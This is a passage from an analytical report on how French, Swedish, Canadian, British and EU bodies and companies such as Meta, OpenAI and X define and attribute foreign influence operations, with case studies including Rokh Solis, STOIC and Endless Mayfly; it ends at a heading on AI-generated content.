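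Viginum's work on an operation ends when it has shown that the four criteria are met. Brillant said that it has clues at that point, and that other services, notably the intelligence agencies, must find the proof of who is responsible. The phrase "directly or indirectly" makes this division of work possible, because Viginum has to show that someone foreign took part, but not which government paid, or whether any government did.

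Other bodies handle influence that doesn't depend on fake accounts or automated distribution. One deputy asked about an opinion poll commissioned by a magazine whose publisher, according to press reports he cited, had financial links to Emirati intelligence. Roche replied that such a case belonged to the domestic intelligence service and the courts.

### The French municipal elections of March 2026

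For the municipal elections of 15 and 22 March, France set up a network that included Viginum, the interior ministry and the media regulator. Every Friday the network published a bulletin on the operations Viginum had detected, or reported that it had detected none.

Viginum identified four operations. One was Storm-1516, the Russian operation behind the Bucks County ballot video, which copied the campaign website of Pierre-Yves Bournazel, a candidate for mayor of Paris, to mislead voters about his programme. Another, Matryoshka, the network that spread the celebrity deepfakes in the United States, circulated fake news reports under the names of *Le Monde*, Euronews and other outlets. A third, which Viginum named Hydras Danbau, used more than 100 Facebook pages and 73 French-language websites to spread divisive content.

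The fourth, Rokh Solis, attacked the left-wing party La France Insoumise. One website carried a rape accusation against the party's candidate in Marseille, supposedly from a former colleague, and another accused the party's candidate in Toulouse of paedophilia. The operators also invented an Islamist project that appeared to endorse the party's candidates, then a Catholic nationalist group to denounce the project.

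In its technical report on Rokh Solis, published on 11 June, Viginum concluded with high confidence that four of the websites formed a single network, because they shared features such as an IP address and had all appeared between 9 and 19 February. Two of the sites also carried images made with Gemini, Google's AI model. Viginum used the images to connect the sites to each other and did not treat the use of an American model as a sign of American origin.

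Viginum had separate evidence of foreign involvement. One site's metadata contained Hebrew characters, a TikTok account that promoted the campaign was located in Israel, and some accounts shared posts or hashtags associated with ELNET, a pro-Israel organisation. Viginum concluded that a foreign actor was "at least indirectly" involved. It judged that Blackcore, an Israeli influence firm with similar methods, was probably behind the campaigns, but could not determine the operators' exact role. Dhiver said that Viginum could not identify a sponsor, if there was one, from open sources.

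None of these signs would be convincing alone. Anyone can share a hashtag, and an operator can plant misleading metadata. At an earlier Assemblée nationale inquiry, a speaker warned that a state could use APT31, a hacking operation usually associated with China, so that China would be blamed. The location of the account and the overlap with Blackcore's tools make the Israeli connection more credible, but they don't show that the Israeli government took part. The American definition of foreign malign influence would require evidence of government involvement, whereas under the French decree a foreign company's involvement is enough.

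The gap mattered politically. At the April hearing Arnaud Le Gall, a deputy from La France Insoumise, suggested that officials find it easier to name a hostile state than a friendly one. Officials had already linked the attack on Bournazel to a Russian group, but had named nobody for the attacks on Le Gall's party. Roche answered that investigators already knew Storm-1516's infrastructure. Brillant said that linking an operation to a known group can take six hours, while linking one to a new group may take two and a half months. The June report, which named an Israeli firm, supports their explanation. But it came nearly three months after the vote, and an operator who starts afresh for each election could expect a similar delay.

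Viginum judged that the operations had little visibility and had not distorted the information available to voters. But one person quoted by Euronews (2026) was certain that defamatory posts, which thousands may have seen during the legal silence before the vote, had affected the second round. Brillant told deputies that no study has found a reliable way to measure the effect of a manipulation campaign. Under French law, only an election judge can decide afterwards whether interference altered a result.

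Viginum can report fake accounts to the platforms but cannot order anyone to remove content. The platforms decide whether the accounts break their rules, and Roche thought the weekly bulletins had made them more cooperative. Viginum had a more dependable remedy against the network of John Mark Dougan, an American who took refuge in Russia and whose fake local news sites were part of Storm-1516's campaign. Dougan had set up nearly 120 such sites for France since the previous summer. Viginum reported those with .fr addresses to the French domain registry, which wrote to the supposed owners to confirm their identity. In 99 percent of cases nobody replied, and the registry suspended the sites within about six days without having to decide whether they were foreign.

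In July the government proposed stronger measures. Its bill, the *Projet de loi relatif à la lutte contre les ingérences étrangères* (Sénat, 2026), uses much of the wording of Viginum's criteria but sets a higher threshold for harm, requiring that the falsehoods threaten "serious and imminent" damage to interests such as the nation's independence or its republican institutions.

### Sweden and Canada

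Brillant told deputies that outside France only Sweden has a comparable body. Sweden opened its Psychological Defence Agency in January 2022, reviving a Cold War idea that a country under pressure must protect its people's will to resist. The agency's task is to identify, analyse, prevent and counter foreign malign information influence and other misleading information directed at Sweden or Swedish interests. Its mandate therefore depends on an operation's target as well as its source and, unlike the French one, does not require artificial, massive distribution.

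The agency can respond to open hostility as well as covert operations, because it doesn't have to find fake accounts before it acts. In 2023, after people living in Sweden burned copies of the Quran in public, the Swedish government said that Russian-backed actors were spreading the false claim that the state was behind the burnings. The agency could track and rebut that claim, but it had no authority over the protesters or Swedes who argued about them. Foreign and domestic content are harder to separate when residents spread a damaging falsehood, as many did with a rumour that social services were kidnapping Muslim children.

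Much of the agency's work avoids the problem because it helps the public regardless of where a message comes from. It trains officials, supports local authorities and news organisations, and teaches people to recognise manipulation. A French deputy said at the April hearing that Swedes know their agency much better than the French know Viginum.

Canada divides intelligence work between two agencies. The Communications Security Establishment, which intercepts foreign communications, may not direct its intelligence work at Canadians anywhere or at anyone in Canada, although it may use publicly available information. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service can investigate inside the country. Its founding act lets it collect information on suspected threats, including foreign-influenced activities that harm Canada's interests and are clandestine, deceptive or threatening to someone. The act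 excludes lawful advocacy, protest and dissent unless they accompany such a threat. Before it investigates, the service needs reasonable grounds to suspect a threat, a standard far below proof.

Rapid Response Mechanism Canada, a team in the foreign ministry, does the work most similar to Viginum's. It monitors open sources for manipulation by foreign states and reports how likely it is that a state was involved. After a 2023 campaign on the Chinese app WeChat against Michael Chong, a member of parliament, the ministry called China's role "highly probable" but said it could not prove that China had ordered the campaign.

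When Justice Marie-Josée Hogue's public inquiry into foreign interference reported in January 2025, no federal body in Canada was responsible for monitoring domestic activity online. Hogue recommended that the government consider creating one to monitor public online material for falsehoods that could affect Canadian democracy. Police can investigate crimes regardless of who commits them, but they do not follow public debate in general. University researchers do some of this monitoring with federal funding, through the Canadian Digital Media Research Network. Unlike the foreign ministry's team, they can study a rumour without first deciding whether it came from abroad.

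The Canadian arrangement protects citizens from government monitoring of their opinions, but it leaves gaps. A false story that starts in Canada may be nobody's responsibility until a foreign state picks it up, and then become the foreign ministry's even though its content has not changed. If officials do not know where a story started, each body has a reason to think that it is someone else's responsibility. Hogue's proposed body would close the gap, but it would also let the government monitor domestic content, which it cannot do under the other mandates.

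### A criminal test that British platforms must apply

The United Kingdom's National Security Act 2023 makes foreign interference a crime. A person commits it by using coercion, misrepresentation or another crime to bring about certain effects, such as interfering with political processes in the UK. The person must intend the effect or be reckless about it. Misrepresentation includes lying about one's identity, so running a fake British account can count. The conduct must also be linked to a foreign power, a requirement the Act calls the foreign power condition.

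One way is to act for or on behalf of a foreign power, meaning a foreign government, one of its agencies or a governing party. Conduct qualifies if the foreign power instigated, directed, funded, assisted or agreed to it. The connection can be indirect, for example through a chain of companies. The person must know of the connection, or know enough else that they reasonably ought to know of it. A freelancer who had no reason to suspect that a foreign government was behind a client would not qualify in this way.

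The other way to meet the condition is to intend the conduct to benefit a foreign power. No contact or payment is necessary, and a prosecutor does not have to show which foreign power the person had in mind. A British citizen who runs fake accounts on her own initiative to help Russia win support could therefore meet the condition, although she would fall outside all three American tests. If she makes the same arguments honestly under her own name, she does not commit the offence, because she has used no coercion, misrepresentation or other crime.

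The British condition is narrower than the French criterion in one respect, because a foreign company acting only for profit is not a foreign power. An operation like Rokh Solis would therefore qualify only if evidence showed that its operators had worked for a foreign government or meant to help one.

The Online Safety Act 2023 lists foreign interference as a priority offence, so platforms must have proportionate systems to keep such illegal content from users and remove it quickly. Ofcom, the communications regulator, published guidance in December 2024 on how to judge whether content is illegal. A platform must have reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offence, including the poster's state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. It doesn't have to meet the criminal standard of proof.

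The platform must base its judgement on all relevant information reasonably available to it. Under Ofcom's guidance, this includes the content itself, complaints, the user's profile, the account's activity and published information. For foreign interference, the post alone will rarely be enough, because a British troll and a foreign contractor can write the same words. A moderator would have to consider, for instance, whether the account's claimed location fits its activity, whether it posts in coordination with other accounts, and whether a government or research group has linked those accounts to a foreign state. If a bot posted the content, the act directs the platform to consider the state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control it.

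What counts as reasonably available depends partly on the platform's size and capacity. A large company with its own investigators may be able to infer a foreign connection that a small forum cannot. Any company can ban fake accounts in its own terms and remove them on that ground, without deciding whether a foreign power is involved. Ofcom doesn't order the removal of particular posts, but it can fine a company that neglects its duties up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

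### Degrees of connection in the European Union

The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, defines foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) as a mostly legal pattern of behaviour that threatens or could harm values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour is manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and the actors may be states or non-state groups, including their proxies inside and outside their own territory. As in France, the definition focuses on behaviour, and a message doesn't have to be false to qualify.

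In its third report on FIMI threats, of March 2025, the service added an exposure matrix, which classifies the channels that take part in an operation by the strength of their connection to a state. It has four grades:

- Official channels speak openly for the state, as an embassy's account does.
- State-controlled channels are outlets that a state runs or whose editorial line it controls.
- State-linked channels conceal their connection, but investigators have evidence of one.
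- State-aligned channels behave consistently in line with a state's operations, but investigators have not established a link.

*Hacking Minds and Machines* (Kovalčíková, Filipova and colleagues, 2024), a study for the EU's security research institute, describes Chinese activity that shows how the grades would work. Chinese embassies' social media posts and the state broadcaster China Radio International belong in the two open grades. China has also supplied material to European outlets that published it without disclosing its source. An outlet with a documented arrangement of this kind could count as state-linked. After the pandemic began, more Chinese messages appeared as anonymous articles on fringe sites, which made attribution harder. Without evidence of who placed the articles, an analyst could call such sites aligned at most.

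The matrix lets the service publish a map of an operation in which some connections are firm and others tentative. The 2025 report covered 505 incidents and some 38,000 channels, far too many to investigate each one fully.

The lowest grade, "aligned", is the weakest. A European blogger who sincerely agrees with Moscow may repeat the same stories at the same time as Russian outlets, and content and timing alone cannot fully distinguish the blogger from a concealed Russian channel. The External Action Service has no wiretaps and imposes no penalty, so it can use a looser standard than American surveillance law does, but readers may not notice that "aligned" is not an accusation. Such labels also involve political choices. Kovalčíková and colleagues point out that political and technical criteria can differ when governments decide whether a cyber incident is foreign interference.

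EU governments have tried to keep this work directed outwards. The European Commission's Democracy Shield, a plan to protect elections, media and public debate, includes a new centre for democratic resilience. Brillant said France insisted that the centre must not monitor public debate inside member states, because that is a matter of national security. Roche described France's main concern as avoiding what happened in Romania, where judges annulled a presidential election. France would prefer the centre to persuade other governments to adopt the French definition, so that national agencies would look for the same deceptive behaviour and leave content alone.

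## How platforms and AI companies decide where an operation comes from

Viginum and the EU's diplomatic service work mainly from public posts. Platform companies can also see which devices an operator uses, where the logins come from and who pays for the advertisements. Many public judgements about where influence operations come from therefore appear in takedown reports, in which companies describe operations they have removed. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has issued such reports since 2017. AI companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, now publish similar reports about people who use their models for propaganda. Each company decides for itself how much evidence it needs before it names a country.

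### What counts as evidence

Investigators often begin with technical traces, such as IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections to the internet), devices, phone numbers and web hosting. An address alone is weak evidence, because its owner may have nothing to do with the operation. Stamos (2018), then Facebook's chief security officer, wrote in *How Does Facebook Investigate Cyber Threats and Information Operations?* that operators commonly use rented servers or computers they have broken into. Several unusual traces together are stronger evidence, because an operator can rent a connection in almost any country but needs great discipline to change every device, payment method and habit at once.

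Coordination between accounts shows that they belong to the same operation. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes freelancers in eight African countries who ran nearly identical advertisements, often within two days of each other, and disguised sensitive words in the same way, writing "4ng0la" and "fr@nce". Meta inferred that someone was sending them instructions outside its platforms. Ordinary users can share the same material without instructions, so Franklin, Hundley and colleagues (2024), in an earlier Meta *Adversarial Threat Report*, warn that sharing an operation's links is not enough to attribute an account to it. Stamos gave more weight to shared secrets, such as two groups holding the same unpublished stolen documents.

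Investigators also compare an operation's methods with those of earlier operations. According to Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026), new Russian campaigns sent readers through a chain of web redirects similar to that used by Doppelganger, an operation that has imitated European news sites since 2022. Such similarities suggest a common source, but operators can also copy methods described in takedown reports.

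Working hours can reveal where operators are. According to Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022), a network in China posted during the Chinese working day instead of when its American and Czech audiences were awake. The evidence is often less clear. Franklin and colleagues found that a Bangladeshi network posted between 07:00 and 21:00 GMT, most heavily from 13:00 to 18:00 (19:00 to midnight in Bangladesh), and noticeably less on Fridays. That looks like a paid shift with a weekly day off, but it would fit several other countries too.

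Operators rarely pay for advertisements in a currency that reveals where they are. A Russian network in Meta's August 2026 report paid in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. The Bangladeshi network, which targeted its own country, was an exception and bought its few advertisements mostly in taka.

Outsiders often look first at political motive to decide who is behind an operation, but Stamos ruled out that method for Facebook, which had no intercepted communications or human sources to show what a government wanted. He later gave reporters the rule of thumb that "the sexiest explanation is usually not true" (First Draft, *Facebook's ex-security chief on disinformation campaigns*). Content can also mislead. One Iranian network ran accounts posing as right-wing supporters of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and others posing as young liberal women protesting against his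 government. *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022) describes a network in Mexico that supported two rivals for the same office.

Many investigations start with a tip. In 2018 the security company FireEye alerted Facebook to a network in Iran. In 2026 information from OpenAI led Meta to a Russian operation built around a fake Israeli think tank, the International Burke Institute, with invented analysts and an invented index of national sovereignty. An AI company can add to what a platform learns from operators' posts because it sees what they type into its models.

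### A decision not to name anyone

On 31 July 2018 Facebook shut down 32 Pages and accounts and declined to say who ran them. The obvious suspect was the Internet Research Agency, the Russian firm behind the fake American accounts of 2016. Stamos explained the decision by applying four methods of attribution to the case:

- **Political motive.** Facebook offered no assessment.
- **Coordination.** A known Agency account had been an administrator of one Page. But genuine political groups had also interacted with the Agency's content in the past, so the connection was not conclusive.
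- **Methods.** Some resembled the Agency's, but Facebook and others had described those methods in public, and another group could have copied them.
- **Technical forensics.** The traces did not support high confidence. Facebook gave them to US law enforcement, which had far more information.

Facebook removed the 32 accounts early because an event was approaching, but it might have learned more by waiting. Chad Greene, its director of security, wrote that investigators prefer to keep watching an operation while they are still learning from it, because a takedown warns the operators. Early removal protects the audience but can end an investigation before anyone knows who was responsible.

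The accounts might have belonged to the Agency, which had good reason to hide better after Facebook exposed it, or to someone else. Stamos called it "wishful thinking" to expect companies to always identify persistent operators with high confidence.

### What the phrases mean

Stamos divided attribution into two tasks, identifying the operators and connecting them to a principal. For the second, he used a ten-step scale from Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict. It runs from "state-prohibited", where a government actively stops attacks from its territory, to "state-integrated", where the attackers are part of the government's own forces. Stamos classed the Russian military intelligence officers who stole emails in 2016 as "state-integrated". He wrote that most observers placed the Internet Research Agency between "state-encouraged" and "state-ordered".

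Meta's later reports rely on a few stock phrases instead. The table gives their usual meaning, judging by how the company has used them.

| Phrase | What it means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Originated in" a country | The operators worked mainly from there | Their nationality, employer and client |
| "Links to individuals in" a country | Evidence connects particular people there to the accounts | Whether they worked for themselves, a firm or a government |
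| "Links to individuals associated with" an organisation | Those people have some tie to the organisation | Whether its leaders ordered the operation or knew of it |
| "Links to" a named firm | The firm took part in the operation | Who hired the firm |
| "Likely working on behalf of" someone | Meta has made a judgement about the principal | How strong the evidence is |
| "Links to" a named state agency | Evidence connects the operation to part of a government | Who in the government approved it |

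Readers are most likely to misunderstand the phrase "originated in." The August 2026 report describes a network that praised military cooperation between Russia and African governments as "originating in France and Spain," even though Meta found that its operators were freelancers, likely working for Russians who wanted to obscure where the network came from. A Russian origin also does not necessarily mean that the Kremlin was responsible. In 2024 Meta could not estimate how many of the Russian campaigns the Russian authorities had run or coordinated, according to the broadcaster Moldova 1, citing Politico.

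Franklin and colleagues connected the Bangladeshi network to individuals associated with the Awami League, then the governing party, and a Croatian one to individuals associated with the youth wing of the governing HDZ party. "Associated with" could describe an official, a volunteer or a contractor.

Meta was more definite about STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv that it linked to fake accounts posing as Jewish students and African Americans. It banned the firm and sent it a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI named STOIC a day later, after finding that the operation had used its models. Neither company named a client. In June 2024 the *New York Times* reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid for the campaign, which the ministry denied.

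Companies rarely use their strongest wording when they attribute an operation, and news reports tend to strengthen it further. In February 2020 Facebook announced that it had found "links to Russian military intelligence services" behind a network aimed at Ukraine and its neighbours. *Facebook Says It Dismantles Russian Intelligence Operation Targeting Ukraine* (2020), a Reuters story in The Moscow Times, opens by describing the accounts as "used by" Russian military intelligence. The change is small, but a person with links to an agency may not be acting on its orders.

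Meta's reports also attach no probabilities to words such as "likely," so readers cannot tell whether "likely" reflects the same confidence in every case. American intelligence analysts, by contrast, follow a written standard in which "likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 80 percent.

### Removal without attribution

Meta can leave open who directed an influence operation because its main rule against such operations applies to foreign and domestic networks alike. The rule prohibits coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), Meta's term for coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate in which fake accounts are central. Stamos similarly said that Facebook could remove the 32 accounts because they were deceptive, regardless of who owned them.

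Because the rule covers both foreign and domestic operations, Meta's record of removals is unusual evidence of how much covert influence is domestic. Meta had removed more than 200 networks by December 2022, and Nimmo and Agranovich found that two-thirds of them had focused wholly or partly on people in their own country. Government agencies in Malaysia, Nicaragua, Thailand and Uganda had targeted their own populations.

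Around 90 percent of the networks in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region were at least partly domestic. In Europe, and in the Middle East and North Africa, more than two-thirds were at least partly aimed abroad.

Meta updated some of these figures in August 2026.

| | December 2022 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks removed | More than 200 | "Hundreds" |
| Countries of origin | 68 | 81 |
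| Countries targeted | More than 100 | At least 135 |
| Networks from Russia | 34 | 53 |
| Networks from Iran | 29 | 41 |
| Third-largest source | Mexico, 13 | China, 14 |
| Share aimed solely abroad | About a third | No new figure |

The missing figure matters because the balance between foreign and domestic networks may have changed. None of the nine case studies in the August report describes a network aimed only at its own country. In the December 2025 report, three of the seven newly described networks were purely domestic, in Poland, India and Moldova. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) from March includes a domestic operation in Pakistan, and Meta writes there that it aims to report comprehensively on the CIB networks it disrupts. A few dozen cases are still too few to establish a trend.

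The older figure counts each network once, whether it has three accounts or more than a thousand, so it doesn't measure how many people saw the posts. It includes only networks that Meta found. It is also based on comparing the operators' location with the audience's, so a local firm secretly working for a foreign government can look domestic.

Still, domestic deception is a large part of the problem even where officials worry most about foreign operations. Ahead of the 2024 European Parliament elections, most of the EU-focused inauthentic activity that Meta had disrupted was domestic, according to Franklin and colleagues. Much of it came from people associated with local candidates, who used fake likes and comments to make politicians look popular. An agency with a foreign-only mandate could have done little about this domestic activity.

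### An American network with two descriptions

In 2022 Twitter and Meta removed accounts that had promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. They gave data on the accounts to researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika, a company that analyses online networks. Meta named only the United States as the accounts' country of origin, whereas Twitter gave two "presumptive" countries, the United States and Great Britain. According to the researchers' report, *Unheard Voice*, neither company had publicly named an organisation or shared the technical details of its investigation.

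The researchers themselves found that the accounts sometimes shared articles from outlets that the US government funds, such as Voice of America, and links to websites that the US military sponsored. This suggests government involvement but doesn't prove it, since private supporters of American policy might share the same material. A researcher who worked on the data described, in the law and national security publication Lawfare, a mixture of open military activity and covert activity that was plainly pro-American but offered few clues about who ran it.

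In November 2022 Meta announced that it had linked 39 Facebook accounts, 26 Instagram accounts and 16 Pages to "individuals associated with the US military". The operators posed as residents of countries such as Iraq, Kazakhstan and Yemen, but posted mostly during US East Coast business hours. They had spent about $2,500 on advertising, paid in US dollars and British pounds.

The pounds are consistent with Twitter's mention of Great Britain, but people can pay in pounds from anywhere. Outsiders cannot know why the descriptions differed without technical details. The companies may have seen different accounts, had different evidence or required different levels of proof. Meta's statement also did not establish that commanders had approved the network. The *Washington Post* reported in September 2022 that the Pentagon had ordered a review of its clandestine influence operations, so officials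 took the matter seriously before Meta publicly linked the network to the military.

Most of the network's posts received little or no response from real users. The case still matters because Meta applied its rule to people connected with its own country's armed forces and listed the network in the same report as networks from Russia and China.

### A network of unknown origin

In May 2024, Franklin and colleagues reported under the heading "Unknown origin" that Meta had removed 1,326 Facebook accounts, 80 Pages, a Group and an Instagram account. The network targeted Moldova and Madagascar, two countries with little obvious connection. In Moldova it criticised the government's efforts to join the EU and posted about Ilan Shor, a politician under international sanctions. In Madagascar it promoted Siteny Randrianasoloniaiko, a presidential candidate, and attacked the incumbent, Andry Rajoelina.

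The operators used browsers that hide a user's identity and sent their traffic through servers in Lithuania and in Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova where Russia keeps troops. Their mistakes allowed Meta to connect the activity in the two countries but didn't reveal where the operators were. They spent about $42,000 on advertisements, paid for mostly in dollars and euros.

Meta did not infer that Russia was responsible just because the Moldovan posts suited Russian interests. A Moldovan party or businessman could have wanted the same posts, and a firm with clients in both countries could explain the campaign in Madagascar. This caution mattered little to Meta, which could remove the accounts anyway. An official whose powers depended on a foreign origin would have had no finding to justify acting against the network, which had well over a thousand accounts.

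Meta reached a firmer conclusion about another Moldovan network five months later. Meta's *Taking Action Against Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Moldova* (2024) reports that a set of fake Russian-language news brands came mainly from Transnistria. Meta linked the network to individuals from Russia and Moldova working there, including people who sold fake likes and followers. In the earlier case, the only link to Transnistria was that some of the servers were there.

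The better evidence still doesn't settle whether the operation was foreign. The network would probably count as domestic under a test based on location, because the operators worked inside Moldova's internationally recognised borders. A test based on nationality would give a mixed result, because Meta connected both Russians and Moldovans to the operation. A test based on who directed the operation would be inconclusive, because Meta did not name whoever paid the operators.

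### An Iranian operation that Meta named after seven years

In August 2018 Facebook acted on a tip from FireEye and removed a network that it traced to Iran. The network's operators had run fake news outlets and civic groups since 2013, many under the name Liberty Front Press. More networks that behaved similarly followed. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, named the wider campaign Endless Mayfly. In December 2025 Meta attributed the campaign to the International Union of Virtual Media, a propaganda group that the United States says Iran's Revolutionary Guard owns or controls.

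Meta connected the networks to one another through habits that the operators did not fully abandon:

1. For years, many of the websites used the same small Iranian hosting company and a narrow range of IP addresses.
2. In early 2024 many of them moved to a new set of addresses at the same time. The operators apparently wanted to escape detection, but the simultaneous move showed that the sites belonged together.
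3. Recent sites shared recycled tracking codes, the same plugins (add-on software) and similar page footers.
4. Searches showed that this combination was extremely rare. They also led investigators to an Iranian web designer who had run a central part of the original Liberty Front Press network, and whose work connected it to websites aimed at the 2024 US election.

This is strong evidence of continuity, because a rare combination that recurs over almost a decade is hard to explain as chance or imitation. One shared plugin would not be evidence of a link, and any designer can have several clients. Meta wrote that several lines of internal and public evidence tied the networks to the Union itself, but it described this evidence in much less detail than the technical links between the sites. OpenAI had already named the Union in May 2024 as the group behind an Iranian operation that used its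 models to write and translate articles. This supports Meta's conclusion, although the two companies may have relied on some of the same public research.

The revision changed the operation's status under American law. A network that merely originates in Iran may be the work of private people, in which case it would fall outside the definition of foreign malign influence, but a body controlled by the Revolutionary Guard is much easier to connect to the Iranian government. The Treasury had sanctioned the Union in October 2020 under Executive Order 13848.

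### Thirty-five accounts that posed as Americans

On 27 August 2026 Meta disclosed that it had removed 31 Instagram accounts and four Facebook accounts that originated in Iran and targeted the United States. The operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They ran political meme accounts and tagged real journalists and politicians in the hope of working with them. Their posts, some of them made with AI, attacked Republicans and discussed immigration and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts.

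The operators connected only through American and Canadian servers, so the simplest technical evidence pointed to North America. Meta nevertheless reported finding "links to actors in Iran". It did not explain what the links were, with good reason, because operators would use the details to hide better next time. Outsiders therefore have to accept the conclusion largely on Meta's reputation.

That conclusion was also narrower than some accounts of it. *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026), an article by the advocacy group Combat Antisemitism Movement, calls the network "Iranian regime-linked", but Meta had mentioned actors in Iran and no government. The group may be right, since someone in Iran took considerable trouble to influence American politics. But Nimmo and Agranovich had noticed that the Iranian networks Meta removed from early 2021 were traced to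 small groups, such as academics and people who had taught English, with no apparent connection to the state. They could not tell whether new groups had become active or the state had learned to hide its role.

According to the Combat Antisemitism Movement, a Meta spokesperson told the news site Axios that attempts to recruit politicians and news organisations failed. The spokesperson called the engagement "meaningful but limited". Meta also gave information about the network to US law enforcement, which can investigate the operators in ways a company cannot.

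### X's country labels

In November 2025 X, formerly Twitter, tried to let users see where accounts were based without waiting for a company's investigators to expose a network. It added an "About this account" page to each profile, which gave the account's country or region and details such as the date it joined and how often it had changed its username.

Within hours of the labels appearing, users found that several popular accounts that posted as patriotic American supporters of President Trump had foreign labels. One, MAGA Nation, had almost 400,000 followers and was labeled as Eastern European. A fan account for Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, had about a million followers and a Nigerian label. Trump's opponents presented such accounts as evidence of foreign interference, but X pays popular users a share of its revenue, so many of the owners may only have wanted money. The labels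 don't show who, if anyone, directs an account.

Some of the data was also wrong. X first displayed the country where each account was created, but soon removed this because it was unreliable for older accounts. Travel can change an account's apparent location, as can a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another place. X added a warning to profiles when it suspected that the user was on a VPN.

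The mistakes harmed people. X's label placed Motasem Dalloul, a journalist in Gaza, in Poland, and some users accused him of lying about where he was. He answered with a video of himself among Gaza's ruins. His phone may have connected through a foreign network, which is common where local service has collapsed. Other users circulated screenshots in which the US Department of Homeland Security's account appeared to come from Israel. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said the screenshots could not be genuine because the feature had never shown a location for government accounts.

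X's system is most likely to be right about people who are not trying to hide. A casual user who earns money from American politics may not bother to disguise where they connect from. The Iranians behind the 35 Meta accounts, however, took care to appear to be in the United States and Canada. A label based only on their connections would have made their invented identities more convincing. Meta had to investigate the whole network to find out that the location was false.

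### Who checks the companies

No court or regulator routinely reviews a company's attribution before it becomes public. Other investigators provide most of the scrutiny, and they sometimes find an operation before the company does. Gong, a Croatian organisation that monitors elections, exposed part of the HDZ network before Meta removed it. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found suspicious accounts on X that led Meta to STOIC's operation on Facebook. French investigators at Viginum also helped Meta understand the Russian campaigns in Africa.

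Governments can test an attribution with evidence that companies don't have. In December 2022 Meta named two Russian companies, Structura and the Social Design Agency, as responsible for the Doppelganger operation. The EU sanctioned both in 2023, and the US Treasury did so in 2024. The US Justice Department later tied the operation to the same companies and to ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government.

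Agreement of this kind is reassuring, though the sources are less independent than they appear. Governments and researchers read one another's reports, and the companies decide which data to release. The profession is also small. Ben Nimmo, for example, worked for Graphika and Meta before joining OpenAI, which helps explain why the companies' reports use similar language.

Scrutiny has become harder since 2022. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, it stopped giving researchers regular sets of removed posts and began to charge heavily for data. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers used to follow public posts, and Stanford sharply reduced the work of its Internet Observatory. Meta (2026) lists a report on CIB nearly every month in 2020 and 2021, but the company moved to quarterly reports in 2022 and to two a year from December 2025. The August 2026 report mainly covered action from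 the first half of the year, so voters may learn of an operation months after its removal.

A company may also hesitate to accuse the government of a country where it employs staff or sells advertising. The *Washington Post* reported in 2023 that Facebook delayed removing fake accounts run by an Indian army unit in Kashmir after executives in India objected, and then did not announce the takedown. A company's totals leave out cases it chooses not to publish, and outsiders cannot count them.

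One remedy would be a common standard of evidence. The legal scholar Eichensehr (2020) proposes one for governments that publicly blame other states for cyberattacks. It would require them to give enough detail for others to check the accusation. Companies are not bound by the international law she discusses, but the same principle would suit their takedown reports. However, the most persuasive evidence is often also the most useful to the people running the operation. A company could reduce this problem by showing the evidence in confidence to several outside researchers, as Twitter and Meta partly did in 2022.

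Others have proposed an international body to attribute state-sponsored cyberattacks. In *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, Eichensehr argues for keeping many separate investigators, because private groups are often faster and more detailed than governments and fill gaps when governments prefer to stay silent. This argument is stronger for influence operations, because a government may itself be behind the operation, as seems to have been true in several of the domestic cases that Meta found.

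### What government tips added

Companies can see what happens on their own services better than anyone else, but they see little beyond them. According to Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, governments can combine technical forensics, history and geopolitics with human sources and intercepted communications. An intelligence agency may therefore know who ordered an operation when a platform can show only that fifty accounts belong together. Lin adds that some uncertainty always remains, even when governments combine all this evidence.

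Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote in a companion piece to Stamos's that tips from governments helped the company attribute suspicious behaviour, connect people who seemed unrelated and watch for operations that had not yet begun. Facebook relied partly on information from the US government to conclude that Russian military intelligence was behind the leaked emails of 2016.

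The US government's tips to platforms first stopped in July 2023, when a federal judge in Louisiana restricted contacts between officials and platforms in the case that became *Murthy v. Missouri*. Meta reported in November 2023 that the government had not shared any threats related to foreign election interference since the ruling. The FBI resumed some sharing in 2024, but the closure of its Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025 removed the companies' regular point of contact.

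The loss affects removal less than attribution. Meta still found the Iranian network of 2026 through an internal investigation, and it could ban fake accounts without knowing who paid for them. But it lacks evidence from outside its platforms, especially about money and instructions. In 2024 Franklin and colleagues asked governments to explain, when possible, how operations such as Doppelganger ran their technical and financial infrastructure. Companies can get some help elsewhere, as Meta did from OpenAI and Viginum, but neither can compel a bank to produce records.

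Government tips also carried risks, and Gleicher wrote that Facebook had to vet the source and credibility of what officials told it. A tip about specific accounts, with evidence the company can check against its own records, is more useful and less open to abuse than a general warning like the one that preceded the Hunter Biden story.

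## What AI-generated text and video do to the evidence of origin

Investigators traced many of these operations through details the operators revealed by accident, such as a shared hosting company or working hours that didn't fit their claimed time zone. Generative AI can remove some of this evidence, such as grammatical mistakes, but it doesn't hide who paid for an advertisement. It also creates new evidence, much of which only the company running the model can see.

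Influence operators have adopted generative AI quickly. Meta found some use of it in every network the company described in August 2026. According to Meta, AI-made content had been an occasional tactic of the best-resourced groups a year earlier.

### Clues that AI weakens

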